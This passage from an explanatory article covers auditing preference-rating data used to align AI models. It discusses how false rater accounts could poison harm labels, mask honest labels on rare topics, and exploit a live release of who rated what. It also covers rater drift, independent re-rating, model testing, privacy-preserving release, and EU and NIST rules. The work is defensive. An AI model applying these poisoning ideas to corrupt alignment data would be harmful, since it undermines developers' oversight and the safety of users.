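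Those percentages depend on the arbitrator. When Song and colleagues had Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge pairs from the test set, all three agreed on only 48%. Other evidence did suggest that the confirmed labels conflicted with the rest of the data. A model trained on the whole dataset preferred the recorded choice in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed contradictions. But labels from a sincere minority could produce the same pattern.

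Correcting the labels had a modest effect. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96% when the researchers reversed or removed confirmed errors, and to 68.79% when they deleted flagged pairs without an arbitrator.

The method doesn't delete a record whose prompt has few close neighbors, since a strange result there may reflect an unusual topic rather than a wrong label. This exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts, which included only 39 confirmed errors. The exemption is sensible for cleaning data, but in a security audit human reviewers should check those prompts, because a few false labels can dominate a rare topic.

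The shortcut also loses much of Shapley's protection against masking, because it shows the model only one neighbor at a time. If an attacker supplied most labels on a subject, the honest labels would look wrong.

### When honest raters change together

Many raters may shift at once without coordinating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material, or other strain at work, could change what people prefer. For example, tired or distressed raters might favor responses that offer immediate emotional support over ones that suggest practical help. If this affects a share f of ratings and changes the chance of preferring the supportive response by δ, the overall preference shifts by

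f · δ

If 20% of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47, which adds 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward. With a drift penalty of 0.3, as in the earlier example of a risky answer and a refusal, training would raise the odds of the supportive response by about 49%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

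Their framework recommends looking for changes during a work session, after an increase in sensitive prompts, or around an update to the guidelines. In a coordinated attack, the change might instead be concentrated in one topic and a few accounts. These patterns can overlap, so the comparison needs to account for who received which prompts.

The paper also describes an audit of finished models. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety requests, with at least five responses to each. The auditor measures features such as how early a response offers emotional validation and how often it redirects the user to other help. A planned pilot would compare versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, from three successive stages of training. The paper reports no results from the pilot, and even a positive result wouldn't show that raters'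 stress was the cause.

The table shows how closely the evidence for each method matches an attack by false raters.

| Method | What researchers tested | Deliberate manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions, Min and colleagues | Preference labels flipped to imitate bias | Planted errors, but no attacker trying to avoid detection |
| In-context Shapley, Song and colleagues | Existing errors in HH-RLHF | No planted attack in the main experiments |
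| Rater-state audit, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk | No experiment yet | No |
| Influence functions, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* | Poisoned document summaries | Yes, but not in ratings |
| Representation tracing, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | Instructions with hidden triggers | Yes, but not in ratings |
| Search for influential sets, Konrad and Kuschnig | Simulations and existing statistical datasets | No |

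### Asking independent people to rate again

Tracing can show that certain labels matter without showing that they are wrong. New raters should therefore judge the suspicious items, the responses closest to the limit, and a random sample of the rest. They should come from a different source than the original raters, and they shouldn't see the original labels or know which items are suspicious. If the topic concerns a particular group, some of the new raters should belong to it.

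The random sample provides a baseline for ordinary disagreement, as the random pairs did in Min and colleagues' survey.

The direction of the corrections also matters. Suppose new raters correct 40 labels on a topic. If 21 change from "safe" to "harmful" and 19 change the other way, ordinary disagreement is a good explanation. If the split is 36 to 4, something has shifted the limit. The cause could be an attack, a confusing instruction or a strict new team, and the developer should find out which before releasing the model. Refitting the cost model with the new labels will show how much the shift matters.

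### Testing the finished model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that held-out ratings from the same raters can't reveal a bias those raters share. The final test therefore needs prompts and judges with no connection to the rating project. The prompts should also differ from those in the trusted set in step 4, since the developer may have used that set to repair the data.

The test should include enough prompts to estimate the harmful-answer rate for each topic. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 independently sampled prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate on such prompts is below about 1%. But if those prompts are split equally across 14 categories, each category has only about 21, and zero harmful answers in a category is consistent with a true rate of up to 13% at the same confidence level. Topics found to be vulnerable in earlier steps need many more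 prompts than the others.

The test should also include harmless requests, because an attacker may have tightened the limit. The auditor should set the acceptable rates of harmful answers and needless refusals before seeing the results. If step 3 found an influential cluster, training a second version of the AI model without that cluster's ratings would show whether the change in the cost model affects actual responses.

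### Publishing ratings without exposing raters

Outsiders can rarely repeat these checks. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should publish each person's ratings instead of only a combined label. HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses, first included only average scores and later added individual ones. Xu and colleagues also cite an analysis that found developers of major models had almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Some laboratories may run leave-out tests internally, but outsiders have little way to tell because developers report so little.

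Documentation templates only partly fill the gap. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used template that Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, includes questions about who collected the data and how they were paid. Good answers help an auditor trace where the data came from, but the auditor can't refit a model from a description of its raters.

Publishing individual ratings can compromise raters' privacy. Suppose a developer also releases the gender (two categories), age band (four) and ethnicity (five) of 60 raters. With 40 possible combinations for 60 people, many raters would be the only one with theirs. A colleague could recognize them and read all their judgments about sex, religion or self-harm. Removing names wouldn't prevent this, and a long series of opinions can itself be revealing.

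In a safer public release, the developer would identify each account by a random code and leave out demographic details. Outsiders could still test how concentrated the ratings are among a few accounts and refit the constraint with some accounts left out. The developer could let outside auditors study demographic subgroups under a confidentiality agreement. It should also delay the release until rating has finished, because a live record of who rated what would show an attacker which topics have the fewest raters.

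### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act has the most directly relevant legal provisions. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 10 requires developers to manage the origin and labeling of their data and examine it for likely biases. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

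A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system. Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of new general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, with some exceptions for open models. Neither set of rules requires a leave-out refit or limits the share of ratings that one person can provide.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses alignment data more directly, but its guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 publication *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends tracking the provenance of training and alignment data and checking it for poisoning and tampering before use. A developer could follow that advice by examining only the pooled dataset and miss a small group of fake accounts that controls the harm labels.
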